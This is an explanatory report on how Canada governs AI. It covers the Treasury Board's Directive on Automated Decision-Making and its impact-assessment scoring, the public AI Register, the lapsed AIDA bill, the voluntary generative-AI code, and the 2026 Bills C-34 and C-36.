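# Canada's Treasury Board directive on automated decisions and the rest of federal AI governance

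## Who is responsible for AI in Canada's federal government?

Canada has no general statute on artificial intelligence, but the federal government has rules for its own departments. The central one is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making ("the directive"), in force since 2019 and last revised in June 2025. It applies when a department uses an automated decision system, meaning any technology, AI or not, that assists or replaces an official's judgment in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Sorting immigration applications is a typical case. The directive doesn't cover companies. Another department was supposed to regulate them through the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which lapsed in Parliament in January 2025.

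The split between the government's own use of AI and everyone else's follows the line between two much older parts of the federal machinery.

### The Treasury Board and its secretariat

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that dates from 1867. It is the only cabinet committee with a basis in statute, according to the *Transition 2025 Briefing Book* (2025) of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS); a prime minister can rearrange the others at will. As the government's management board, it decides how departments spend money and run themselves. TBS is the department that supports the board. A minister, the President of the Treasury Board, gives TBS its policy direction and takes its proposals to cabinet.

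TBS's *Secretary Transition* (2024), a briefing book for its incoming top official, lists the department's four core responsibilities as spending oversight, administrative leadership, acting as employer, and regulatory oversight. The rules on AI fall under administrative leadership and come from the office of the Chief Information Officer (CIO) of Canada. The CIO's post is based on section 6 of the Financial Administration Act and has the rank and powers of a deputy head, the civil servant at the top of a department. The office is not large; it had about 400 people around 2021, according to *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform* by Boots (2026), a former federal digital official.

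One team within it, Responsible Data and AI, handles the directive. Its director, Macdonald (2025), described the job in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* as strategy, policy and guidance on how federal departments use automation and AI. TBS's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (2024) sets out the wider remit, which includes government-wide direction on data, information technology, security, privacy and access to information.

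### ISED, the AI minister and the rest

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, is responsible for regulating AI in the private sector. ISED developed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which François-Philippe Champagne tabled as industry minister as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27.

In 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney's government created the post of Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation and gave it to Evan Solomon. He works within the ISED portfolio and is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, as shown by his full title in Ha's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026). The short title "AI minister" is a little misleading, because the Treasury Board and its President still control the rules that bind federal departments.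 Solomon is responsible for AI in the economy, and he took the post promising that the government would not "over-index" on regulation, as The Canadian Press reported in *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025). He told the agency that he would bring back the privacy half of Bill C-27 without its wide-ranging AI provisions. The government's broader plan is AI for All, the national strategy described in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

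Several other bodies have a part:

- The Privy Council Office, which is the prime minister's own department, supports AI work that cuts across policy, programs and services.
- Global Affairs Canada speaks for the country on AI at the G7, the G20, the OECD, the United Nations and the Council of Europe.
- Justice Canada gives the legal advice behind federal policy, international work and domestic regulation.
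- Shared Services Canada supplies departments with computing infrastructure and hosting, and advises them on AI and automation.
- Sector regulators deal with AI where it turns up in products they already oversee: Health Canada has guidance on medical devices that use machine learning, and Transport Canada has guidelines for testing automated vehicles.
- The Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament and not to a minister, oversees the privacy statutes for federal institutions and for business, a field in which the government also plans a new digital regulator, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026).

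None of these bodies has general authority over AI. A company that builds a hiring tool, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and a department that screens benefit claims answer to different institutions, and there may be no AI-specific rule that applies to the company.

### How a directive differs from a statute

Parliament passes statutes, which can impose duties on anyone within its constitutional reach. A Treasury Board directive is an instruction from the government to itself. Its legal basis is section 7 of the Government of Canada's *Financial Administration Act* (1985), which lets the Treasury Board act for the Privy Council (in practice, cabinet) on "general administrative policy in the federal public administration". The same section covers that administration's organization and finances.

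The Board uses this power to issue policies, and directives under those policies set out more detailed duties. TBS's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has the same source of authority as its parent, the Policy on Service and Digital, which is the Board's general policy on federal services, information, data and technology. The directive refers to the policy's authority clause, as does TBS's *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025), another directive under the policy, on managing technology and information. Guides and guidelines rank below directives and are advice. The difference matters because federal AI documents look much alike. Macdonald's slides label the automated decision-making directive a "mandatory policy instrument" and the government's generative AI guide as guidance.

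The power in section 7 applies only to the federal public administration. Within it, the Policy on Service and Digital covers only the organizations included under section 6 of the policy. TBS's *Guideline on Service and Digital* encourages all other federal departments and agencies to follow the accompanying advice "as appropriate", but TBS cannot require them to do so.

The Treasury Board has no power to give orders to companies, because they are not part of the federal administration. That takes an Act of Parliament, or regulations under one, which is why AIDA had to be a bill. As a federal management committee, the Treasury Board also has no say over how Ontario or Quebec runs its offices, because the constitution gives each province its own government and civil service. The directive therefore doesn't protect a resident whose provincial welfare claim is processed by an algorithm.

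The directive affects suppliers indirectly. It covers systems that a department buys as well as those it builds, and the department is responsible for both. If a department has to test a system, explain its results and publish an assessment of it, it needs access and documentation from the vendor and must secure both in the contract. The supplier's duty therefore comes from the contract, lasts as long as the contract does, and is enforced by the department. A supplier that sells the same software to a bank has no such duty unless the bank asks for the same terms.

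Parliament does not vote on changes to the directive. The directive's 2023 text calls for a review every two years, and at other times if the CIO of Canada decides. After the third review, the CIO announced the result to deputy heads and departmental CIOs in a TBS message, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Changes to the parent policy follow much the same process. In 2025, the Treasury Board approved a set of amendments, and the CIO's office told departments by email.

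The Treasury Board can change the directive without a debate in the House of Commons, so it can fix problems quickly. TBS revised the directive twice between June 2022, when the government introduced AIDA, and June 2025. AIDA did not become law in that period. But a later Treasury Board could also weaken or withdraw the directive without a debate.

The government enforces the directive internally, without an independent regulator, and a breach is not an offence and carries no fine. The Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate that the Financial Administration Act allows. For a department, these measures can range from extra reporting to a loss of delegated authority. For an official, they can include discipline. Someone harmed by an automated decision cannot sue for breach of the directive itself. They can ask the Federal Court to review the decision on ordinary administrative-law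 grounds, such as unfair procedure, and a judge may give some weight to the department's failure to follow its own policy.

Internal enforcement also depends on TBS knowing what departments do. In a review of the Policy on Service and Digital, TBS (2026) found that the reporting requirements were unclear, that many departments considered them burdensome, and that they did not meet the needs of the CIO's office. The reviewers found few outright contradictions between Treasury Board policies but uncertainty about which requirement takes precedence when two apply. They judged results across government "modest at best". The review covers the parent policy and not the directive itself, so it does not measure how well departments follow the rules on automated decisions. But the same office oversees both, and it is now rewriting the parent policy in what TBS's *Strategic plans, policies, standards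 and guidelines related to government digital services* calls a "reset".

### Who answers inside a department

Formal responsibility starts with the minister and deputy head of each department. TBS (2008) explains in a framework for its policy instruments that they manage their own department's people, resources and activities, while the Treasury Board ensures that the government as a whole is managed coherently. TBS therefore writes the rules on automated decisions but does not run the systems, so the immigration department is responsible if an immigration tool goes wrong.

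Below the deputy head, responsibility is less clearly assigned. The Directive on Service and Digital makes the departmental CIO responsible for the strategic management of technology, information and data. In January 2026 the CIO of Canada issued TBS's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026), which recommends that a different official, the chief data officer, take a lead role in AI adoption and in the department's AI governance and policy. The guide recommends this because most AI uses or produces a lot of data, and chief data officers already work on data analysis. If a department has no chief data officer, the role goes to whoever manages its data governance or digital work.

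Under the guide, the chief data officer helps program staff decide whether AI suits the problem before anyone buys a system, and advises whether the department's data are good enough to support it. If they are not, TBS suggests tools that need less data, such as software that automates routine steps by fixed rules. Departments should also hold off investing until they have people who can understand and maintain the system. Teams working on high-stakes projects, such as predictive modelling with personal information, should consult the chief data officer and privacy and security staff throughout the project's life. TBS also wants each department to write its own AI strategy and measure how its systems perform after launch.

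Most of this is phrased as "should", and TBS says in the guide that it does not change the CIO's existing duties. The CIO therefore has a mandatory responsibility for technology and data, while the chief data officer is only the recommended lead on AI. There is no rule for settling a disagreement between them without going to the deputy head. This probably works fine where the two get along, but it makes it hard to determine afterwards who should have stopped a bad project.

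### What moved in 2025 and 2026

In TBS's *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital* (2025), the CIO's office told departments that the 2025 amendments clarified the role of organizations that provide services to the rest of government but did not change anyone's existing powers, duties or functions.

In September 2026, Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada, a new organization under Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement. It takes in Shared Services Canada, the Canadian Digital Service (a small team that builds online services) and "selected functions" of TBS and the procurement department, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026). Carney's office did not name the TBS functions.

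Observers disagree about how much the new agency will take over. The newsletter Governance Matters (2026), in *Implementing AI in Government*, understood the change as putting all the core digital functions, "policy and money", in one place. If so, the office behind the directive might be leaving TBS. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*, suggests a narrower change, in which the agency absorbs teams that run applications and other technology services and takes charge of buying. The narrower reading fits the official wording better, and neither the announcement nor Hemmadi's report lists the directive among the transfers. Even if staff moved, the legal power would stay with the Treasury Board, because section 7 assigns it there.

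Cabinet can move a unit between departments without a new statute. It moved the Canadian Digital Service in July 2023 through the Government of Canada's *Order Transferring from the Treasury Board Secretariat to the Department of Employment* (2023), and the team is now in its third organization. The government also wants to establish Digital Transformation Canada in law. Morrison (2026) reported in *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* that legislation to create it is part of the budget bill, which had passed first reading by November 30. The bill is C-43, the Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026).

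### The instruments by date

| Date | Instrument or body | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | Funding programme |
| April 2019 | Directive on Automated Decision-Making takes effect | Treasury Board directive |
| April 2020 | Directive on Service and Digital takes effect | Treasury Board directive |
| June 2022 | AIDA, in Bill C-27 | Bill; died January 2025 |
| April 2023 | Directive on Automated Decision-Making, third review | Amendment |
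| September 2023 | Code of conduct for advanced generative AI | Voluntary code |
| Fall 2023 | Guide on the use of generative AI | TBS guidance |
| November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research body |
| March 2025 | AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025–2027 | TBS strategy |
| June 2025 | Directive on Automated Decision-Making, fourth review | Amendment |
| August 2025 | Policy and Directive on Service and Digital | Amendments |
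| November 2025 | AI Register | Public list |
| January 2026 | Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities | TBS guidance |
| June 2026 | AI for All | National strategy |
| June 2026 | Bill C-36 | Bill |
| September 2026 | Digital Transformation Canada | Federal organization |
| November 2026 | Bill C-43 | Bill, past first reading |

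## What does the directive require, and whom does it leave out?

It can be hard to tell who is responsible for AI in a federal department, but the directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program that uses an automated decision system responsible for the system's compliance, unless the deputy head names another official. The first requirement is to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire that rates the system from Level I (little impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The rating determines how much notice people get, whether experts review the system and whether software can refuse someone without an official's involvement.

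### How the AIA produces a rating

The May 2026 version of TBS's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The answers earn points, up to these limits:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
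| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Data and impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points, and the algorithm for only 15. The algorithm questions in TBS's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) cover whether the method is a trade secret, whether it is hard to explain and whether it keeps learning in use. In the impact section, the department rates how much the decision could affect people's rights, dignity, health and finances, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". It also estimates how long the effects would last and whether they are reversible.

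These ratings are the department's opinion of its own project. The department must give written reasons for many of them and publish the results, so outsiders can at least see the reasoning and disagree with it. The department completes the AIA at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the finished system matches the plan. It publishes the second set of results on the government's Open Government Portal in English and French.

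TBS tells teams that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But on risk questions, a team that never looked for a problem can get a lower risk score than a team that found one. A few questions offer "unsure" as an answer, including one on whether the training data contain biases.

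The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can take 15% off the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

A hypothetical tool that scores applications for a small-business grant gets 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%. The department earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, so the risk score is not reduced and the tool is at Level III. One more mitigation point would put the department above 80%, which would reduce the risk score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and move the tool to Level II.

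The reduction is therefore all or nothing, and it matters most for systems just above a threshold. A department could qualify for it without consulting anyone, since the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points, or 87% of the total. After the rating, only a new AIA with updated information can lower the level, so putting the required safeguards in place isn't enough on its own.

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, warned that people can misread scores from tools like the AIA, especially when documentation is sparse. In the grant example, for instance, both versions have the same risk score, but someone who saw only the final level would think one was much safer.

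### What rises with the level

The directive sets the safeguards for each level in an appendix. These are the main ones in TBS's 2023 text:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
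| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

That one mitigation point would matter to grant applicants. At Level III, an official must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the system before it operates. At Level II, the software could refuse applicants by itself, and the appendix would require no special approval.

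The duty to explain decisions also grows with the system's level. At Level I, the lowest, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must explain its decision to each person who is refused a benefit or service or faces regulatory action. The explanation must be in plain language and mention any relevant way to challenge the decision. People affected by a Level I system aren't told that software was involved, so they have little reason to look for the published explanation.

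Peer review is a fairly weak check. The department chooses the expert, who can come from a university, another government body, a non-governmental organization or a contractor. It can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review. It can also skip the review if it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

Other duties apply at every level. The department must set up tests for bias in the data and the model before launch, and monitor the results afterwards. It must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works. If the government buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside reviewers.

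### What changed in June 2025

The previous revision, in April 2023, extended the directive to decisions about government employees, including hiring, performance management and security screening. TBS told departments at the time that the revision also required them to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launching a system.

For the next revision, TBS took comments until January 8, 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page. The draft, TBS's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required departments to:

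- test systems for accuracy and possible human rights violations, as well as bias
- record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where officials override the system, and use those records to fix problems
- make sure that ways to challenge a decision are timely, effective and easy to use
- send TBS a summary, before launch, of how the system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive.

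The last proposal would fill a gap in the 2023 text, which required departments to publish information on a system's performance but not to report to TBS on whether the system complied. TBS's overview of the review also proposed that the office of the Chief Information Officer monitor how departments carry out the directive and publish an annual summary of their reporting.

At least some of the draft became part of the directive. The AIA guidance of May 2026 refers to a second reporting clause, 6.5.2, which did not exist in 2023. In the draft, that clause covered the summary for TBS, so the summary is probably now mandatory. The guidance also includes the draft's requirement that departments approve updates to an AIA. Some of its clause numbers are higher than the draft's, which suggests that TBS added or split some clauses after the consultation.

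The revision probably also dropped the duty to release government-owned source code, which was clause 6.2.6 in 2023. The draft removed that duty and reused the number for the government's right to test proprietary software, and the AIA guidance now uses 6.2.6 for that right. If so, the revision gave TBS more information about these systems but removed one way for outsiders to inspect them.

The draft did not ban any type of system, and the AIA guidance doesn't mention a ban either. The strictest control in the 2023 text requires the Treasury Board's approval for a Level IV system.

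The 2023 text exempted Agents of Parliament, the watchdogs such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner who report to Parliament. It's less clear whether they are still exempt. TBS's guide to the directive's scope, updated on June 24, 2025, doesn't list them among the excluded bodies. This is weak evidence that they are now covered, because TBS first published the guide in 2024, when the exemption still applied.

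AIGS Canada, an AI safety advocacy group, wanted TBS to go further and adopt safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it asked for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The closest thing to a safety case in the draft was the summary for TBS, but a senior official in the department that wants to use the system would approve it.

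*SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a proposed compliance framework from a Canadian company, gives June 24, 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to meet the revised requirements. Some of its other figures, including a count of 48 AIA questions, conflict with TBS's, so the date would be more reliable with a second source. It does fit TBS's practice in 2023, when existing systems also had one year to adapt.

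Even with the 2026 deadline, the April 1, 2020 cut-off still determines whether the directive applies to a system. A system from 2022 had to meet the new requirements by June 2026, while one from 2018 is still exempt unless the department has significantly modified it since the cut-off.

### Who and what falls under the directive

A system falls under the directive only if it meets all five conditions in TBS's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department must use the system, and must have developed, bought or significantly modified it after April 1, 2020. The system must also play a part in an administrative decision, replace or assist human judgment, and be in production.

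The first condition limits the directive to institutions listed in schedules of the Financial Administration Act, about 97 by TBS's count. Etemad puts the number at about 400, but TBS's figure is better because TBS administers the directive and shows which schedules it counted.

The Canada Revenue Agency, a very large institution that collects federal taxes, is exempt from the directive because of its founding statute. So is Invest in Canada, which promotes foreign investment. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which don't meet the legal definition of a department.

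A system from before April 2020 comes under the directive if the department upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. Security patches don't count as significant changes, and neither does a move to the cloud or retraining that leaves the system working much as before. A department could therefore keep using an old system for years without completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA).

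The directive applies even if a human makes the final decision. A system is covered if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file. This is sensible, because an officer who reads only the summary may never notice what the software left out. The directive also protects people outside Canada, such as visa applicants.

Coverage depends on human judgment rather than the use of AI, so TBS includes software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined, but excludes software that sorts them by age or province under rules fixed in law. The directive also covers a résumé-screening tool that picks candidates for interviews and a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not a chatbot that points members of the public to government websites.

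Some of these exclusions could still leave people worse off. Neither a program that applies a simple age rule nor a website chatbot needs an AIA, but the program will refuse an eligible person if their recorded date of birth is wrong, and the chatbot can send someone to the wrong benefit page.

Research and testing are exempt as long as the results don't affect real clients. A pilot project is covered if its output contributes to decisions about even a few people.

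National security systems are exempt under the directive's parent policy. When departments use these systems for administrative decisions, TBS still wants them to follow as much of the directive as they can, leaving out only what could harm national security. In some cases they could publish an AIA, because TBS designed the questionnaire to avoid revealing sensitive information. TBS is requesting this rather than requiring it, and describes its approach as still evolving.

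Departments can also ask for an exception. The responsible assistant deputy minister and the departmental CIO must approve the request, which then goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, an internal body that reviews technology projects.

Most everyday office uses of generative AI are outside the directive because they don't involve a decision about a person. An employee who uses a chatbot to brainstorm, draft a document or summarize a news article doesn't need an AIA. The usual rules on privacy, security and information management still apply, and TBS's guide on generative AI adds advice but no binding duties. If the same employee used the chatbot to summarize an applicant's file for an eligibility decision, the directive would apply. A department therefore has to know what its staff use the software for, and can't settle whether the directive applies at the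 time of purchase.

### What departments have made public

In November 2025 the government launched the AI Register, a public list of federal AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries, from 42 organizations. They counted the answers in fields such as who built each system and who uses it, then coded the written descriptions for details about data, training, uncertainty and officials' discretion. They studied only what departments disclosed and did not test how well the systems work.

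About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% were still in development. Departments had built 43% themselves and obtained 38% from outside vendors. Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems. About 21% used personal information, and 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

Government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems, but a tool for employees can still greatly affect the member of the public whose file they are reading. The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, flags travellers and goods as high-risk for officers to examine. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags or whether they have to act on them.

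The researchers found the same gap across the register. Departments described what a system does and how much time it should save, but rarely how they train staff to use it or recognize its mistakes. Many entries did not mention errors or limitations. These omissions make it hard to tell whether an official is making the decision or just accepting the software's answer. They concluded that the register risks showing people the government's AI without giving them a way to contest it.

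That seems right for the register by itself, but the register is only an inventory. The AIA is supposed to provide the detail, and the evidence there is worse. Das and colleagues saw few signs of completed AIAs in the register's entries. They also cite a separate count by the Starling Centre at Western University, which found publicly available government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12.

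Departments did not necessarily break the directive in the other 96% of cases, since some of the tools may be too old to fall under it and others may have no part in decisions about people. Readers can't tell from the register alone, because the fields that Das and colleagues describe don't include an impact level. They would have to work out which of the 409 systems needed an AIA and then search for each one on another government website.

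The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, the best-known case in immigration. The immigration department uses the software to process visitor visas and study and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had left the software out of the register or listed it under another name.

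## What rules apply to AI outside government?

A company that uses software to make the same kind of decision as a federal department doesn't have to follow an equivalent of the directive, but general laws apply. The Canadian Human Rights Act bans discrimination by federally regulated employers and service providers, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) has governed privacy in business since 2001. Parliament wrote neither law with AI in mind. The government has tried to add rules specific to AI through a bill that failed, a voluntary code and, since June 2026, two narrower bills that are not yet law.

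### What AIDA would have required

AIDA, the bill that failed, was Part 3 of the June 2022 privacy bill, C-27. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, set out its text together with the changes that the government later proposed. AIDA covered AI systems in international or interprovincial trade, and most of its duties concerned "high-impact" systems. Anyone who designed, developed, supplied or managed an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to:

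- identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output
- monitor whether those measures worked
- keep records of the measures and of the reasons for the assessment
- notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

Suppliers and managers of these systems also had to publish a plain-language description of them.

Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Harm to a whole community or to an election therefore didn't count unless someone could trace it to individuals. Output was biased if it disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

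A company that broke these duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The same maximum applied to poor record-keeping and to ignoring a dangerous fault, although a company could defend itself by showing due diligence. AIDA's heaviest penalties were for separate crimes, such as knowingly using illegally obtained personal information to build a system, or recklessly releasing one that caused serious harm. A company could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue for these crimes, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

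The minister could order an audit at the company's expense, require it to fix problems, and shut down a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. An AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the minister's own department, would help with this work. That department would be ISED unless cabinet chose another minister.

Section 3 of AIDA excluded federal institutions, as well as products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. ISED (2023) defended the exclusion in a guide for the House of Commons industry committee, arguing that the Charter of Rights already binds government more strictly than business and that the Treasury Board's directive covers federal systems. A vendor that sold a high-impact system to a public body would still have had duties under AIDA. If a federal department used such a system,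 the department would have answered to the Treasury Board and the vendor to ISED.

### The 2023 rewrite and the objections

The original bill left the criteria defining a high-impact system to regulations, which the government would write after Parliament had voted. In a debate recorded on openparliament.ca, one MP asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent the committee a long set of amendments on November 28, 2023, as Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's bulletin, reported. They listed seven classes of high-impact use:

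1. employment decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal
2. decisions on whether someone gets a service, at what price and how soon
3. the use of biometric data to identify people or judge their behaviour or state of mind
4. the moderation and ranking of online content
5. health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that Health Canada already regulates
6. decisions by courts and tribunals
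7. policing.

The amendments also divided duties among the businesses that handle a system. The developer of a machine-learning model for a high-impact system would prepare a model card, a short document describing the model. The supplier of the finished system would test its safeguards and write a manual, and the business running it would provide human oversight. If a system caused serious harm, that business would have to stop running it until better safeguards were in place. General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, got their own rules, including an outside assessment before release. A chatbot that people could mistake for a human would have to identify itself as AI.

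This answered much of the complaint about vagueness. A company selling hiring software could at least tell that the act applied to it. But many of the new duties still had to be carried out "in accordance with the regulations", so the company couldn't yet tell how much testing or oversight would be enough. Cabinet could also add or remove classes without a vote in Parliament. ISED argued that it needed this flexibility because the technology was changing quickly.

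Critics also objected to the choice of regulator, because ISED's job is to help Canadian industry grow and under AIDA it would have policed the same firms. The department answered that a Commissioner with a statutory role would be separate from its other work. The amendments improved the arrangement by giving the Commissioner direct powers to demand information and conduct audits, and to refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The regulator was still not independent, however, because the Commissioner worked in the minister's department and the minister kept the power to order a company to stop using a system.

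Academics and civil society groups complained that ISED had drafted AIDA without a public consultation. Champagne's letter to the committee described extensive feedback, but ISED had received it after tabling the bill, when the basic design was already settled.

Businesses worried about cost, overlapping rules and definitions that differed from those abroad. ISED replied that low-risk uses would need little mitigation, that research would be exempt until a system reached the market, and that the new definitions were closer to those of the European Union and the OECD. The amended text also required the Commissioner to consider the size of each business. The amendments gave companies more certainty but also more work, because they made the act much longer and added duties for general-purpose systems.

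Bill C-27 went to committee in April 2023 and was still there on January 6, 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and all its unfinished government bills, and the law firm Gowling WLG (2026) lists Bill C-27 among those that died. Champagne had warned the committee in 2023 that without the act, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years".

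### The voluntary code

In September 2023, ISED published a stopgap, the *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems*, for companies that build or run systems capable of producing text, images, audio or video. The code's six principles are accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness.

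Each principle has specific measures, and more of them apply to systems open to the public. Developers agree to check training data for bias, test their systems against deliberate attacks and publish what the systems can and can't do. They also agree to work on a free way for people to detect AI-generated content. Companies that manage a system agree to watch for harmful uses after launch and to label a system that people could mistake for a human.

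The first signatories included BlackBerry, Telus, OpenText and Cohere, the best-known Canadian developer of large language models. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not among them. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, publicly rejected the code, saying Canada needed builders more than referees. By March 2025, 46 organizations had signed, and ISED had published a guide to help managers of AI systems apply the code.

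Signing the code creates no legal duty to ISED. The code has no inspections or fines, and a company can leave at any time. A signatory that made false claims about its practices might break the Competition Act's general ban on misleading the public, but that ban applies to any company, whether or not it has signed.

The code was meant to serve until AIDA took effect, and several of its measures resemble duties in the 2023 amendments. Now that AIDA has died, companies that follow the code are no longer preparing for binding rules. Firms can still use it as a helpful checklist, but it gives the public little protection from those that choose not to follow it.

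### Two narrower bills

The government did not revive AIDA when it returned to the subject in 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* describes a split approach, with chatbot rules in one bill and automated-decision rules in another. Fasken also notes that combining privacy with AI had slowed Bill C-27, so the split has a practical advantage. But the two bills leave out most of what AIDA covered, including general duties to test high-impact systems for bias and reduce the harm they cause.

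#### Bill C-34: chatbots

Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, would enact the Digital Safety Act. Most of it concerns social media, but it would also give the companies behind major AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of their chatbots communicating harmful content and have crisis protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AIGS Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect depends on the details.

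A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the companies' safety plans. The maximum penalty would be 5% of global revenue, according to Gowling WLG. These rules would not apply to software that ranks job applicants or sets insurance prices.

In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, law professor Michael Geist (2026) criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations and relying on a commission that doesn't exist yet. His main target was the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but his point about regulations is close to the old objection to AIDA. One government MP replied that settling every issue in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, which Geist found implausible. A Conservative MP cited the government's own estimate that the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to get going. If Parliament passed the bill in early 2027, chatbot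 companies might not have detailed rules until 2028.

As of December 5, 2026, the House heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

#### Bill C-36: automated decisions

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, introduced Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026. The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and require organizations to disclose their use of automated decision systems. Bill C-27's privacy provisions would also have required this disclosure (DLA Piper, 2026).

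Under the bill, people would have a right to an explanation when a system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect" on them. That wording comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People could also write to an employee who can review the result, a right Fasken compares to one in Quebec's privacy law. The bill would treat inferences about someone as personal information. If a lender's software inferred from a customer's purchases that she was about to lose her job, the act would cover that inference.

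Bill C-36 would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament, to the commission proposed in Bill C-34, which would be renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. One of its members would investigate complaints and propose orders and penalties. Companies and complainants could ask the full commission to review the result, then appeal to the Federal Court. Penalties could reach the greater of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and fines for the most serious offences could reach the greater of $25 million or 5%.

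The day after the bill appeared, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) argued in *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act Erodes Federal Privacy* that many of the bill's advertised benefits, including the right to have data deleted, restate rules that have existed for over twenty-five years. It also said the bill fails to deal meaningfully with well-documented harms from AI. The first criticism seems less fair to the automated-decision provisions, since PIPEDA has no specific right to an explanation or a human review.

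According to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026), Geist is concerned that privacy would move to a larger body with several mandates. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital rights group OpenMedia objects that cabinet would appoint the commission and that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also trying to attract AI investment. Critics of AIDA had made much the same complaint about ISED.

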